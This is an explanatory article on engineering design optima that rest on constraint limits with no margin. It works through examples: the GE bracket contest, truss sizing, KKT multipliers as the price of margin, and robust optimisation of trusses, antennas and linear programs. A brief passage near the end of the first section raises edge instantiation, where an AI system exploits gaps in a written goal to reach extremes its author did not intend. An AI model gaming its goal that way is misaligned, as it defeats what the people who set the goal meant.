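# Engineering design optima that sit on constraint limits with no margin

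## Design limits, margins and the question they raise about AI

Design optimisation uses calculation to choose the dimensions, shape or layout of an engineered object so that one quantity, such as weight, drag or cost, is as low as possible within set limits. Engineers use it for aircraft wings, car bodies, antennas and machine parts. The resulting design usually sits exactly on some of its limits. The lightest beam that can carry a given load, for example, has no spare strength, so it can fail if the real load is slightly heavier, or the steel slightly weaker, than the calculation assumed. Engineers therefore deliberately leave a margin between the design and its limits, which adds weight or cost. Their experience may also be relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), since many AI systems search for whatever scores best against a written goal.

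### A bracket as a design problem

In June 2013 General Electric (GE), which makes jet engines, and GrabCAD, a website where engineers share computer models of parts, invited the public to redesign a titanium bracket. The bracket supports the engine's weight while a crew handles the engine, and it stays in place during flight. GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge* asked for the lightest part that would fit inside the outline of the existing one, with four bolt holes and a hole for a pin in fixed positions and no wall thinner than 0.050 inches (1.27 mm). The part also had to carry four loads:

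- 8,000 pounds (35.6 kN) straight up
- 8,500 pounds (37.8 kN) horizontally outward
- 9,500 pounds (42.3 kN) at 42 degrees from the vertical
- a horizontal twist of 5,000 pound-inches (565 N·m)

Each of these is a load case, a set of forces that the specification requires the structure to carry. GE's engineers told entrants to apply the load cases separately and to assume a yield strength of 131,000 pounds per square inch (131 ksi, or about 903 MPa). Yield strength is the stress, or force per unit area, at which a metal begins to deform permanently.

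*SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021), a public collection of 381 designs from the contest with a simulation of each, restates the task as an optimisation problem: find the lightest bracket whose highest stress, over all four load cases, does not exceed the yield strength. Mass is the objective, the quantity to minimise. The design variables are the numbers a designer may change, such as thicknesses and positions. The stress limit, the outline and the minimum wall thickness are constraints, limits that a design must respect. The specification is the written statement of the objective and constraints.

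A textbook, *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022), puts the general problem in one line:

minimise f(x), varying x within its bounds, subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j

Here x is the list of design variables, f is the objective and each g is a constraint, which is negative when the design has room to spare and positive when it breaks the limit. The book also allows constraints that must hold with exact equality. The optimiser, the algorithm that searches for the best x, uses only these numbers, so a requirement that the engineer has in mind but leaves out of the problem has no effect on the result.

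Structural engineers classify such problems by what the variables describe. Sizing optimisation changes the thickness or cross-section of members whose positions stay fixed. Shape optimisation moves joints or boundaries, such as the edge of a hole. Topology optimisation decides where there should be material, which determines how many members and holes the part has and how they connect. *Structural Optimization* (Vanderplaats, 1982), a review of the field's first two decades of work on computers, still listed topology as a subject for future research. By 2013, a mechanical engineering student commenting on the bracket contest could say that the job just needed topology optimisation.

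### Active constraints, slack and margin

A much simpler part shows how an optimum ends up on a limit. Suppose a titanium strap 20 mm wide carries the contest's first load, 35.6 kN, along its length, and only its thickness can vary. Mass rises in proportion to thickness, so the optimiser makes the strap as thin as the constraints allow. The contest's minimum wall is 1.27 mm, but the strap must be at least 1.97 mm thick to keep the stress, which is the load divided by the cross-sectional area, at or below the yield strength of 903 MPa. The optimum is therefore 1.97 mm, where the stress equals the yield strength.

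At that thickness the stress limit is an active constraint, so the design meets it exactly. The minimum-wall limit is inactive because the strap is 0.70 mm thicker than that limit requires. This unused distance between a design and a constraint is called slack. If the load were halved, the wall limit would become active instead, keeping the strap at 1.27 mm, and the stress would fall to about 700 MPa, some 22 per cent below yield. *Engineering Design Optimization* points out that a designer could delete an inactive constraint without changing the optimum. It is hard to know beforehand which constraints will be inactive, though the mathematical conditions for an optimum explain why some are nearly always active.

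*Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter on structural problems, compares slack across different limits using the fraction 1 − σ/σₐ, where σ is the stress in the part and σₐ is the highest stress allowed. A value of 0.1 means the stress is ten per cent below the limit. One team in the bracket contest reported a 480-gram design with a highest stress of 116 ksi, which gives 0.11. Another entrant asked whether 130.9 ksi would be acceptable, which gives 0.0008. The judges received many such questions and let contestants choose their own safety factor, the ratio of the load a part can carry to the load its designer planned for. Since low mass won prizes, choosing a generous factor reduced a contestant's chance of winning.

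Margin is slack that a designer keeps on purpose to cover error and variation. The 480-gram bracket's 11 per cent was margin if the team wanted it there, and only slack if they had not finished trimming. Both are calculated with the same formula, and an optimiser will use up either one if doing so lowers the mass. A designer who wants to keep the margin has to write it into the constraint, for instance by lowering the allowed stress from 131 to 118 ksi. The constraint will then be active at 118 ksi, but the metal will still be ten per cent short of yielding, so an active constraint is a sign of danger only when the limit contains no allowance.

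Engineers also use the word "active" more loosely than mathematicians do. Vanderplaats noted that a design within five per cent of a limit may count as critical, because engineers almost never know material properties, failure criteria and loads more precisely than that. By this standard, the difference between 130.9 and 131 ksi is negligible.

The reason is the difference between nominal conditions, which are the loads, dimensions and material properties that the calculation assumes, and off-nominal conditions, which are any others. Computational Design Lab's *Optimization under uncertainty* gives manufacturing deviations and changes in operating conditions as typical examples. The bracket's nominal conditions included a perfectly stiff pin, perfectly stiff bolts and a temperature of 75 °F (24 °C). Even the strength of the metal was partly a guess, because GE planned to 3D-print the brackets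 and no standard existed for printed titanium of this grade. The company told entrants to assume properties close to those in AMS 4911, an aerospace standard for rolled sheet and plate.

Strength is also distinct from stiffness. Engineers often measure stiffness through compliance, the work a load does in deforming a structure, which is lower for stiffer structures. Whalen and colleagues found that solid, blocky brackets tended to be heavy and stiff, while those made of slender beams tended to be light and flexible. Both kinds could satisfy a stress limit. Many topology optimisation programs minimise compliance with a cap on the amount of material, whereas the contest minimised weight subject to structural performance requirements.

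### Three ways an optimised design can go wrong

An optimised design may sit exactly on a stated limit, fail abruptly once past a limit, or be weak in a respect the specification does not cover. Knowing that a design has one of these faults does not help much in judging whether it has the other two.

The 1.97 mm strap is exactly at its stated limit, so a load one per cent above nominal raises the stress to one per cent above yield. If loads and strengths scatter evenly around their nominal values, about half of all such straps will exceed the limit in use. Sandia Labs' *Design Under Uncertainty* shows the effect in a computed example. It optimises a design with the uncertain quantities fixed at their nominal values, then draws random values for those quantities and checks the constraints again. A significant fraction of the samples violate the constraints. How often real products exceed their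 limits in this way depends on how much allowance those limits already contain.

GE printed the contest's ten finalists, all of which had passed in simulation, and pulled them in a testing machine with loads of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds. According to GE's *Jet Engine Bracket from Indonesia Wins 3D Printing*, one broke and the rest went on to the twisting test. The failure could have come from weak metal, a printing flaw or a mistaken calculation; entrants had complained that their computed stresses changed hugely depending on which surfaces they held fixed. The other nine carried the pulling loads, and the winner weighed 327 grams against the original's 2,033, so removing most of a part's weight does not in itself make it fragile.

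Abrupt failure concerns what happens past a limit. A titanium strap pulled slightly past its yield strength stretches a little permanently but normally keeps carrying the load. A slender column squeezed slightly past its buckling load, the load at which it suddenly bows sideways, may collapse at once. Both could have had the same slack beforehand, because 1 − σ/σₐ measures only the distance to the limit, not what happens beyond it. A column that an optimiser has trimmed exactly to its buckling load has no slack and can also fail abruptly. The contest's organisers planned a relevant test in which they would keep raising the load on brackets that met the requirements to find out how much each could take.

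A design can also be weak in a way that no requirement covers. GE described the bracket as a part that "must withstand strong vibrations during flight", but the contest's requirements set no limit on vibration. They at first included a dynamic load of six times gravity, but GE's team withdrew it while entrants were already at work. The requirements set no limit on bending either. One entrant calculated that the pin moved 0.25 mm in the original bracket and expected it to move 8 mm or more in a design with the least possible material, at least 32 times as far under the same load. A larger margin on stress gives no assurance about quantities that nobody has calculated. As a partial safeguard, the rules let GE's judges consider long-term durability and suitability for production, though neither had a numerical requirement.

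When a specification leaves out a limit, designers tend to exploit the gap. Entrants in the contest asked whether "envelope" meant the exact faces of the old bracket or a box around it, and GE chose the exact faces. They also asked whether they could fit longer bolts, which lowered the calculated stress. One observed that a literal reader could just submit a shell of the minimum thickness without worrying whether it would do the job. Another warned that if simulation alone decided the prizes, everyone would "design to beat simulation".

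Many of these people asked before they used a gap, but a computer program for optimisation does not. *Engineering Design Optimization* says that such a program "tends to exploit any weaknesses you might have in your formulation or model". In its example, a weight calculation has no lower bound on thickness, and the program arrives at negative thicknesses because they give negative weight. This requires no cunning. Removing a constraint enlarges the set of permitted designs, so the best score can only improve or stay the same, and the first sign of a forgotten limit may be a result that looks unusually good.

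### The question about AI

An AI system given a written goal may, like an optimiser given a specification, use every freedom the wording leaves. AI safety researchers use the term "edge instantiation" for the hypothesis that the highest-scoring way to meet a stated goal tends to be an extreme its author did not intend. Engineers have worked for decades with optimisers that do use every such freedom. They have measured how the resulting designs behave when conditions differ from those specified, and they have methods for restoring margin and can calculate what the design gives up in return. How much of this carries over to AI is an open question. A bracket has well-understood physics and a fairly short list of ways to break, whereas a goal such as keeping customers satisfied has no equivalent of yield strength and no agreed list of load cases. However, an AI system that understands language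 may be able to take account of what the goal's author meant, which a program for trimming brackets cannot do.

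## Why a calculated optimum rests on its limits

A calculated optimum usually rests on its limits because the quantity an engineer minimises has no minimum within those limits. Like the mass of the titanium strap, it keeps falling until the design reaches a constraint. Limits on stress, size and deflection affect most structures so strongly that several are typically active at once, according to *Constrained Optimization*. The mathematics of the optimum also shows how fast the minimised quantity rises as the design backs away from each limit.

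### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The general problem is to minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i. The gradient ∇f lists the slope of f with respect to each design variable, and ∇gᵢ does the same for gᵢ. A small change s in the design alters f by about ∇f·s and each gᵢ by about ∇gᵢ·s. The change is an improvement if ∇f·s is negative, and it is permitted if ∇gᵢ·s is zero or negative for every active constraint. Inactive constraints do not matter, because a small enough change cannot use up their slack. At an optimum, no such change is both an improvement and permitted.

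*Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization*, a chapter of *Engineering Design Optimization*, converts this into equations with a theorem called Farkas' lemma. Either an improving and permitted change exists, or there is a set of numbers λᵢ, called Lagrange multipliers, that satisfies the following conditions:

- ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0. Any small change that lowers f must push at least one active constraint past its limit.
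- gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The design respects every constraint.
- λᵢ ≥ 0. A negative multiplier would mean that backing away from the limit improves the design, so the design could not be optimal.
- λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0. For each constraint, the multiplier or the slack (or both) must be zero.

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, called the Kuhn-Tucker conditions in older engineering texts. The last of them, complementary slackness, links the multipliers to the limits. A constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero and does not affect where the optimum lies, so a constraint with a positive multiplier has no slack. In the borderline case, the slack and the multiplier are both zero, and the design touches a limit that is not holding it in place.

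If every constraint had slack, every multiplier would be zero and the first condition would reduce to ∇f = 0, so the objective would be flat at the optimum. The mass of a truss, a frame of straight bars, is the sum of each bar's density times length times cross-sectional area. Mass increases at a constant rate with each area, so it is never flat, and at least one constraint must be active. Likewise, since thickening any one bar adds mass, some active constraint must be preventing that bar from getting thinner. One constraint can do this for several bars.

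Ten constraints allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of active and inactive ones, so in practice engineers use an algorithm to find the right one. In convex problems, where the objective is bowl-shaped and the set of permitted designs has no dents or holes, any design that satisfies the conditions is optimal. In other problems it may not be. In a two-variable example in *Constrained Optimization*, several points satisfy the conditions but only one is a minimum. The conditions also assume that the functions are smooth and that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent.

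### Multipliers as the price of margin

Suppose an engineer decides to stay a small distance δ inside one limit, replacing gᵢ ≤ 0 with gᵢ ≤ −δ. The optimum shifts by some small s, for which ∇gᵢ·s = −δ, while the other active constraints stay at zero. By the first condition, the objective changes by

∇f·s = −λᵢ∇gᵢ·s = λᵢδ

The multiplier is therefore the price of margin: each unit of distance from the limit costs about λᵢ units of mass, drag or money.

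A tie rod, a straight bar that carries only tension, is a simple example. It must carry 100 kN at an allowable stress of 250 MPa. Its mass is proportional to its cross-sectional area A, so the problem is to minimise A subject to 100,000/A − 250 ≤ 0, with A in square millimetres. The lightest rod has an area of 400 mm². At that area, the stress falls by 0.625 MPa for each extra square millimetre, so the first condition gives λ = 1/0.625 = 1.6 mm² per MPa. Keeping the stress 25 MPa below the limit should therefore add about 40 mm². The exact increase is 44.4 mm², because each further MPa of reduction takes more metal than the last.

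MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis* notes that in a linear program, where the objective and all the constraints are straight-line functions, the optimal value is a convex function of each limit. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so a large margin worsens the optimal value by at least the estimated λδ, and possibly by much more.

Some safety margins can be added to an optimal design without making it heavier. *Constrained Optimization* finds the lightest version of a four-bar truss that must satisfy limits on stress and on how far its free end moves. Three bars share one area and the fourth has its own. The optimum rests on the deflection limit alone, with a weight of 44.78 in scaled units. That limit has a multiplier of 14.93, so tightening it by a tenth, from 3 to 2.7 units, should add about 4.5 to the weight. Solving the problem again gives an increase of 5.0. The stress limits have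 multipliers of zero. Among the three bars that share an area, the most heavily loaded works at 61 per cent of its allowable stress, and the fourth bar works at 76 per cent, so an engineer could demand a 20 per cent margin on strength without adding any weight. Without the deflection limit, the weight would drop to 29.6 and both bars would reach their stress limits.

### How often a design on its limit exceeds it

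The tie-rod calculation assumed a load of exactly 100 kN. If the load instead varies between uses, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 5 kN, the 400 mm² rod exceeds its allowable stress in half of uses, because it reaches that stress at the mean load. A rod with 10 per cent more area reaches the limit at 110 kN, two standard deviations above the mean, and exceeds it in about 2.3 per cent of uses.

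| Area (mm²) | Extra metal | Load at the stress limit (kN) | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 100 | 50% |
| 420 | 5% | 105 | 15.9% |
| 440 | 10% | 110 | 2.3% |
| 460 | 15% | 115 | 0.13% |
| 480 | 20% | 120 | 0.003% |

Each step adds the same amount of metal, but the risk falls by a factor of about three at the first step and more than forty at the last. Engineers set margins using the reliability index, which is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the limit.

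The figures depend heavily on what the engineer knows about the load. If the standard deviation is 10 kN, the 440 mm² rod exceeds its limit 15.9 per cent of the time instead of 2.3. The smallest figures are the least trustworthy, because they depend on the bell curve holding for loads so rare that hardly anyone has measured them. The starting figure of 50 per cent applies only when the specified load is the average load. If 100 kN was a cautious estimate and the true mean is 90 kN, the 400 mm² rod exceeds its limit about 2.3 per cent of the time, although the constraint is still active in the calculation.

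The chance that a design exceeds at least one limit grows with the number of active limits. If a design rests on two limits and has an independent 50 per cent chance of exceeding each, the chance of exceeding at least one is 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent. With ten such limits it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. Ten rods with the 10 per cent allowance still have a 21 per cent chance that at least one exceeds its limit. Reducing that chance to 2.3 per cent requires only about 14 per cent more area in each rod instead of 10.

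Independence is a strong assumption. If a single load stretches all ten rods, they pass their limits together and the chance stays at 50 per cent. Metal flaws and cutting errors are more likely to vary separately from rod to rod. A real structure has both kinds of variation, so its risk usually lies between 50 per cent and the figure for independent rods.

### Fully stressed design

Before engineers had general optimisation programs, they often deliberately brought every part to its limit. In a fully stressed design, each member reaches its allowable stress in at least one load case, unless it is already at its minimum size. The method multiplies each member's area by the ratio of its calculated stress to its allowable stress, recalculates the stresses and repeats. If a 500 mm² tie rod has a stress of 200 MPa, four-fifths of the allowable value, the method cuts its area to 400 mm² in one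 step.

*Application of Fully Stressed Design Procedures to Redundant and Non-Isotropic Structures* (Adelman, Haftka and Tsach, 1980) points out that the rule assumes the force in each member stays constant while the member's size changes. That is true of a statically determinate truss, in which the balance of forces at the joints is enough to determine the force in every bar. Mississippi State University's *Statically Determinate and Indeterminate Trusses* gives the example of a flat truss with 11 bars, 3 support reactions and 7 joints. It has 14 unknown forces and 14 balance equations, two per joint, so the forces do not depend on how thick the bars are. Each bar is then a separate tie-rod problem, and the lightest truss is the one in which every bar is as light as it can be. Fully stressed design is therefore exact for such trusses when stress and minimum size are the only limits. The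 four-bar truss is also determinate, but it has a deflection limit as well, which the method would break.

In an indeterminate truss, the balance equations alone can't determine the forces in the bars, which also depend on the bars' relative stiffness. Thickening one bar draws load towards it and away from its neighbours. In 1960, Lucien Schmit, a pioneer of structural optimisation, used a simple example to show that the lightest design for such a truss may not be fully stressed. Vanderplaats called the result counterintuitive and a startling departure from the practice of the time.

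The lightest design of a three-bar truss in *Structural Design Applications of Mathematical Programming Techniques* (Pope and Schmit, 1971) leaves one bar below its allowable stress. Two outer bars and a shorter middle bar meet at one joint. There are two load cases, each a pull of 20,000 pounds (89 kN) in line with one of the outer bars. The allowable stress is 20,000 psi (138 MPa) in tension and 15,000 psi in compression. The fully stressed design has no middle bar, each outer bar has an area of 1 square inch (645 mm²), and the truss weighs 2.83 pounds (1.28 kg). The lightest design weighs 2.64 pounds. Its outer bars are 0.788 square inches each and its middle bar is 0.41 square inches. The highest stress in the middle bar is about 14,600 psi.

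The middle bar saves weight because it helps carry the load in both load cases, while each outer bar is useful mainly in one. The stress-ratio rule keeps thinning the middle bar because it has spare strength. That shifts load to the outer bars, which then have to be thicker.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions reveal the mistake. In the fully stressed design, the constraint that the middle bar's area cannot be negative is active, but its multiplier is −1 pound per square inch. Increasing the middle bar's area by 0.01 square inches adds 0.01 pounds but allows the outer bars to lose 0.02 pounds. *The development of a minimum weight design algorithm using fully stressed design* (1984), an engineering thesis, presents a method that uses negative multipliers to find members that can be resized to save weight.

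The example needs two load cases. Levy (1985), in *On the optimal design of trusses under one loading condition*, showed that the optimum for a truss with one load case and only stress limits is determinate and fully stressed. Kicher (1966), in *Optimum Design*, found that the fully stressed design is also the lightest for a large class of structures under one load case, and for stress-limited determinate trusses under several. The two designs need not coincide for waffle plates (panels stiffened by a grid of ribs) under several loads.

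How far the method falls short of the best design varies widely. Adelman and colleagues compared it with general optimisation programs on models of aircraft structures. Both gave the same design for an aluminium box beam. For a carbon-fibre composite beam, the fully stressed design was about 12 per cent too heavy at a uniform temperature and about 6 per cent too heavy when the temperature varied through the beam's depth. The results were far worse at small temperature loads, apparently because more than one fully stressed design existed and the method settled on a poor one. The method was fast on the skin of a titanium delta wing, where it came within 5 per cent of its final mass in four rounds. That final mass agreed closely with the mass a general optimiser reached after 20 rounds.

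Fleury and Sander (1978), in *Structural Optimization by Finite Element*, likewise found that such rules often give optimal or nearly optimal designs, but that it is difficult to tell beforehand when they will not. Patnaik and Hopkins (1998), in *Optimality of a fully stressed design*, defend the method more strongly and report numerical examples that confirm its optimality. Those examples support using the method on similar structures, but the three-bar truss shows that it does not always give an optimal design.

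### Optima that lie inside their limits

An optimum can lie away from its limits when changing a variable has opposing effects on the objective. Adding insulation to a pipe raises the cost of material and lowers the cost of lost heat, so the total cost is lowest at some moderate thickness. If no constraint rules out that thickness, every multiplier is zero. The cost curve is flat there, so a small error in thickness barely changes the cost. Such cases are uncommon in design. *Design Optimized*, the website of a textbook on the subject, says that design problems rarely lack constraints and that their objectives often rise or fall steadily with the variables.

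More often, some variables end up inside their range while a constraint is active. Pope and Schmit optimise two steel tubes that lean together over a 60-inch (1.52 m) span and carry 66,000 pounds (294 kN) at the top. The variables are the tubes' diameter and the height of the truss. A flatter truss puts larger forces in the tubes, while a taller one needs longer tubes. With a yield strength of 60,000 psi (414 MPa), the best height is 30 inches, which is within its limits, and only the yield constraint is active. Raising the yield strength to 100,000 psi lowers the best height to 20.2 inches, where the buckling constraint is also active.

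A designer can change the free variable with little added weight by resizing the other dimensions to match, but an error in building can still exceed a limit. In the first truss, a height of 33 inches with resized tubes would add less than half a per cent to the weight. If a builder made the truss 27 inches high with the original tubes, the stress would rise by 5.7 per cent and exceed yield.

Rounding can also leave slack. If round bars come only in diameters that are multiples of 2 mm, the tie rod must be 24 mm in diameter, with an area of 452 mm². This is 13 per cent more metal than the calculated optimum, and under the varying load the rod exceeds its limit only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

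### What happens past the limit

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions use only the values and slopes of the functions at the optimum, so they do not describe how a structure behaves once it passes a limit. A strap that would stretch and a column that would collapse can therefore have the same slack and the same multiplier.

Many limits concern behaviour other than breakage. Pope and Schmit use "failure mode" for any behaviour the responsible engineer chooses to limit, including deflection and natural frequency (the rate at which a structure vibrates when disturbed). The four-bar truss rests exactly on its deflection limit, so a load 1 per cent too high makes its end move 1 per cent too far. The load would have to rise by 32 per cent before any bar reached its allowable stress.

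The active constraint may also be a limit on the amount of material. Anantasuresh (2025) finds the stiffest determinate three-bar truss that can be built from a fixed volume of material. All three bars have the same stress, as in a fully stressed design, but it is only 12.8 MPa, about a twentieth of the tie rod's allowable stress. Using slightly more material would violate the constraint but make the truss stronger.

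## Numerical studies of trusses, antennas and linear programs under small errors

A slight overload takes a tie rod only slightly past its stress limit, but in some other optimised designs an error of 1 per cent or less ruins the result. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, mathematicians at the Technion in Israel, published several examples from 1997 onwards. They optimised trusses, antennas and production plans, changed the data slightly, and calculated how the same designs then performed. They also developed a method for finding designs that tolerate such errors and measured how much worse those designs perform when there are no errors.

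### Trusses that resist only the design load

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, looked for the stiffest truss that a fixed volume of material allows. Their program starts with a set of joints and possible bars, then divides the material among the bars to minimize compliance under a given load. A bar that receives no material is left out of the design.

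The paper's smallest example has six joints, two on a fixed support and four that each carry a force. The best truss has five bars and a compliance of 16.000 in the paper's units. One joint is held by a single bar, in line with the horizontal force that acts there. In the model, any non-horizontal force at that joint, however small, makes the bar swing freely, so the compliance is infinite.

Nothing in the specification prevents the optimal design from leaving out braces. A brace that carries no force under the design load adds no stiffness against that load, so its material is more useful in another bar. The volume of each missing brace is therefore at its lower limit of zero.

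The same thing happens in a larger example, a cantilever (a structure held at one end only) on a grid of 9 × 9 joints with 2,040 possible bars. The left-hand joints cannot move, and the design load pulls down on the middle of the right-hand edge. The optimal truss uses only 12 joints. On a scale where its compliance under the design load is 1.00, a stray load only 0.5 per cent as large, applied at a badly chosen joint, gives a compliance over 8.4. Compliance here is force times displacement, so that joint would move more than 1,680 times as far as the loaded joint moves under the full design load. The truss therefore has almost no stiffness in that direction, although the figure does not predict how far a real truss would move, because the model assumes small movements.

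Compliance grows with the square of the load, because doubling the force also doubles the displacement. A stray load of 10 per cent is 20 times as large as one of 0.5 per cent, so it should give a compliance 400 times as high, or more than 3,360. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), a survey of the method and its applications, gives the same figure for 10 per cent loads.

Trusses optimised for a single load can be unstable even when they contain no very thin bars. In *Global Optimization of Robust Truss Topology via Mixed Integer Semidefinite Programming*, Yonekura and Kanno (2009) optimised three cantilever trusses, with 22, 51 and 67 possible bars, for a single load. They required every bar in the design to have a cross-section of at least 10 cm², but all three optimised trusses were unstable.

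The joints in these trusses turn freely, whereas welded or bolted joints resist turning to some extent, so a built version might survive stray loads that make the model collapse. The researchers also used the worst stray loads they could find, so the results don't show how often a real structure would encounter such loads.

### An antenna that depends on exact cancellation

The antenna in the 2002 survey consists of 40 concentric rings with radii from 0.1 to 4 wavelengths. Its response in any direction is a weighted sum of the rings' responses, and the designer chooses the weights. Within 13 degrees of vertical, the response must lie between 0.9 and 1. The objective is to minimise the sidelobe level, the largest response in any direction 20 degrees or more from vertical. The optimal weights give a sidelobe level of 0.018.

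Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then changed each weight at random by up to 0.1 per cent. In 100 trials, the sidelobe level ranged from 97 to 536, so the antenna responded far more strongly in unwanted directions than it was meant to in the wanted ones. Errors of up to 2 per cent gave levels between 2,469 and 11,552.

Such small errors can have this effect only if the rings' contributions are very large and almost cancel. Changing every weight by up to 0.1 per cent changes the response by at most 0.1 per cent of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. For the response to reach 536, that sum must be about 536,000 or more in that direction, yet with exact weights the contributions cancel to 0.018 or less. The specification did not limit the size of the weights.

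Changing the objective did not remove the sensitivity to small errors. When the researchers instead minimised the average squared difference from an ideal response, the root-mean-square error was 0.014 with exact weights and between 0.17 and 0.89 with errors of 0.1 per cent. Nobody built either antenna, and the independence of the errors is a modelling assumption.

### Linear programs with imprecise data

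Linear programs can be just as sensitive to small errors. PILOT4, from the public NETLIB library of linear programs from industry and universities, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) examine one of these constraints in *Robust Optimization*. It requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387, and the optimal solution meets it with no margin. Weights such as 8.598819 and 84.644257 look like measurements or estimates and are probably correct to only three or four digits. If each of these weights could be wrong by 0.1 per cent, the sum could fall short by 104.9, about 4.5 times the required value.

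The cause is again that large terms nearly cancel. At the optimum, one positive term is 104,958.3 and seven negative terms total 104,934.9, a difference of 23.4. An error of 0.1 per cent in the negative total is 104.9, more than four times that difference.

The original paper of 2000 and the 2009 book give the error as 0.1 per cent, but the 2002 survey gives 0.01 per cent. By the same arithmetic, errors of 0.01 per cent would cause a shortfall of at most 10.5, or 45 per cent of the required value, so 0.1 per cent is correct.

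In 1,000 trials with random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the solution broke the constraint half the time, as expected for a design on its limit. In 18 per cent of trials, the shortfall exceeded 150 per cent of the required value. How much this matters depends on what the constraint represents. A shortfall of 104.9 is large next to the required 23.4 but is only 0.1 per cent of the quantities being balanced. If those quantities are, for example, a factory's total output and total use of some material, a mismatch of that size might be harmless.

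Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, repeated the test on 90 NETLIB problems. They treated coefficients in equations and simple numbers such as 1 or 3/4 as exact, and changed the rest at random by up to 0.01 per cent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution then broke at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of its required value. In six of these, the violation exceeded 100 per cent. In PILOT4 it reached 210,000 per cent, which must come from a different constraint from the one above. Any smaller violations in the other 77 problems could still matter in practice.

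According to Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a guide from a maker of optimisation software, small changes to the data of most practical problems change the answer only slightly. The guide describes solving the problem again with the new data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski kept the old solution, which better matches a bridge or an antenna that already exists, so their results do not mean that optimisation problems are generally unstable.

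How a modeller writes a problem also affects its sensitivity. Ordóñez and Freund (2003), in *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Measures for Linear Optimization*, found that 71 per cent of NETLIB problems are ill-posed as written, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can leave them with no solution or no finite optimum. After standard software had simplified the problems, only 19 per cent were ill-posed. For example, if a model contains the same equation twice, a tiny change to one copy makes the two contradict each other, but deleting the duplicate prevents this. Ordóñez and Freund allowed changes to equations and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did not, so the 71 per cent is not directly comparable with the 13 in 90.

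### The robust counterpart

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's remedy begins with a list of the errors that the design must tolerate. The uncertainty set is the range of data values against which a design must hold, such as every coefficient within 0.1 per cent of its nominal value. The robust counterpart is the optimisation problem rewritten so that every constraint holds for all data in that set. For a linear program with variables x, objective cᵀx and constraints Ax ≤ b, it is

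minimise t, subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in the uncertainty set

Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, lists three common sources of error: forecasts, measurements, and the difficulty of building a design exactly as calculated. One formula can cover all three, because a variable that comes out 1 per cent too large affects a constraint in the same way as a 1 per cent increase in its coefficient.

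An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many possibilities, so a computer cannot check them one by one. It needs a formula for the worst case. Take a single constraint, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, in which each coefficient aⱼ may be wrong by up to δⱼ. If all the errors can be as harmful as possible at once, they add δⱼ|xⱼ| for each term, and the safe constraint is

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

This interval version goes back to a 1973 paper by A. L. Soyster. It is often more cautious than necessary, because independent errors rarely all take their worst values together. The ellipsoidal version leaves out the most extreme combinations. It covers all errors dⱼ for which Σ(dⱼ/δⱼ)² ≤ Ω², where Ω is a number the designer chooses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the most these errors can add to the left-hand side is Ω√(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²), so the safe constraint becomes

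Σ aⱼxⱼ + Ω√(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b

The square-root term is a margin. If δⱼ is the standard deviation of an independent error, Ω works like the tie rod's reliability index. If δⱼ is instead the largest possible size of an independent, symmetric error, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−Ω²/2), or about 1 per cent when Ω is 3.03. With that Ω and 100 uncertain terms of equal size, the ellipsoidal margin is about 30 times the largest possible error in one term, while the interval margin is 100 times that error. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that the ellipsoidal version is suitable only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and large ones very rare.

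Both margins grow with the size of the variables, which is essential for the antenna. Its response to the wanted signal must stay within a range only 0.1 wide, so no fixed margin inside that range could absorb errors in the hundreds. The robust counterpart penalizes large weights, so its solution cannot depend on them.

For a truss, the uncertain data are the loads. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid that contains the design load and all stray loads up to a chosen size, and a matrix Q describes its shape. The compliance stays at or below τ for every load in the set exactly when

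xᵀA(t)x ≥ ‖Qᵀx‖²/τ for every displacement x

where A(t) is the stiffness matrix of a truss with bar volumes t. The left-hand side is twice the energy stored in the bars. If the truss can move in some way without stretching any bar, that energy is zero, while the right-hand side is positive as soon as some load in the set pushes in the direction of the movement. An unstable truss therefore fails the test however large τ is. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, a type that computers can solve efficiently.

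### What protection costs

A robust design usually performs slightly worse under nominal conditions than the ordinary optimum. Bertsimas and Sim named this loss in *The Price of Robustness* (2001). It can be tiny for a truss with one design load. In the six-joint example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski allowed stray loads up to a tenth as large as the design load. The robust truss keeps the five original bars and adds three thin ones, which contain about 3.5 per cent of the material. Its compliance is 16.148 under the design load, 0.9 per cent higher than that of the ordinary optimum, and 17.400 under the worst allowed load.

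The robust cantilever gives up even less stiffness under the design load, where its compliance is 1.0024, or 0.24 per cent above the optimum. The 1997 paper gives its worst-case compliance as 1.03 and the 2002 survey as 1.003, but both are negligible compared with 3,360. The loss is small because compliance grows with the square of the load. At equal stiffness, a load a tenth as large produces a hundredth of the compliance, so the truss needs only about a hundredth as much stiffness against stray loads as against the design load.

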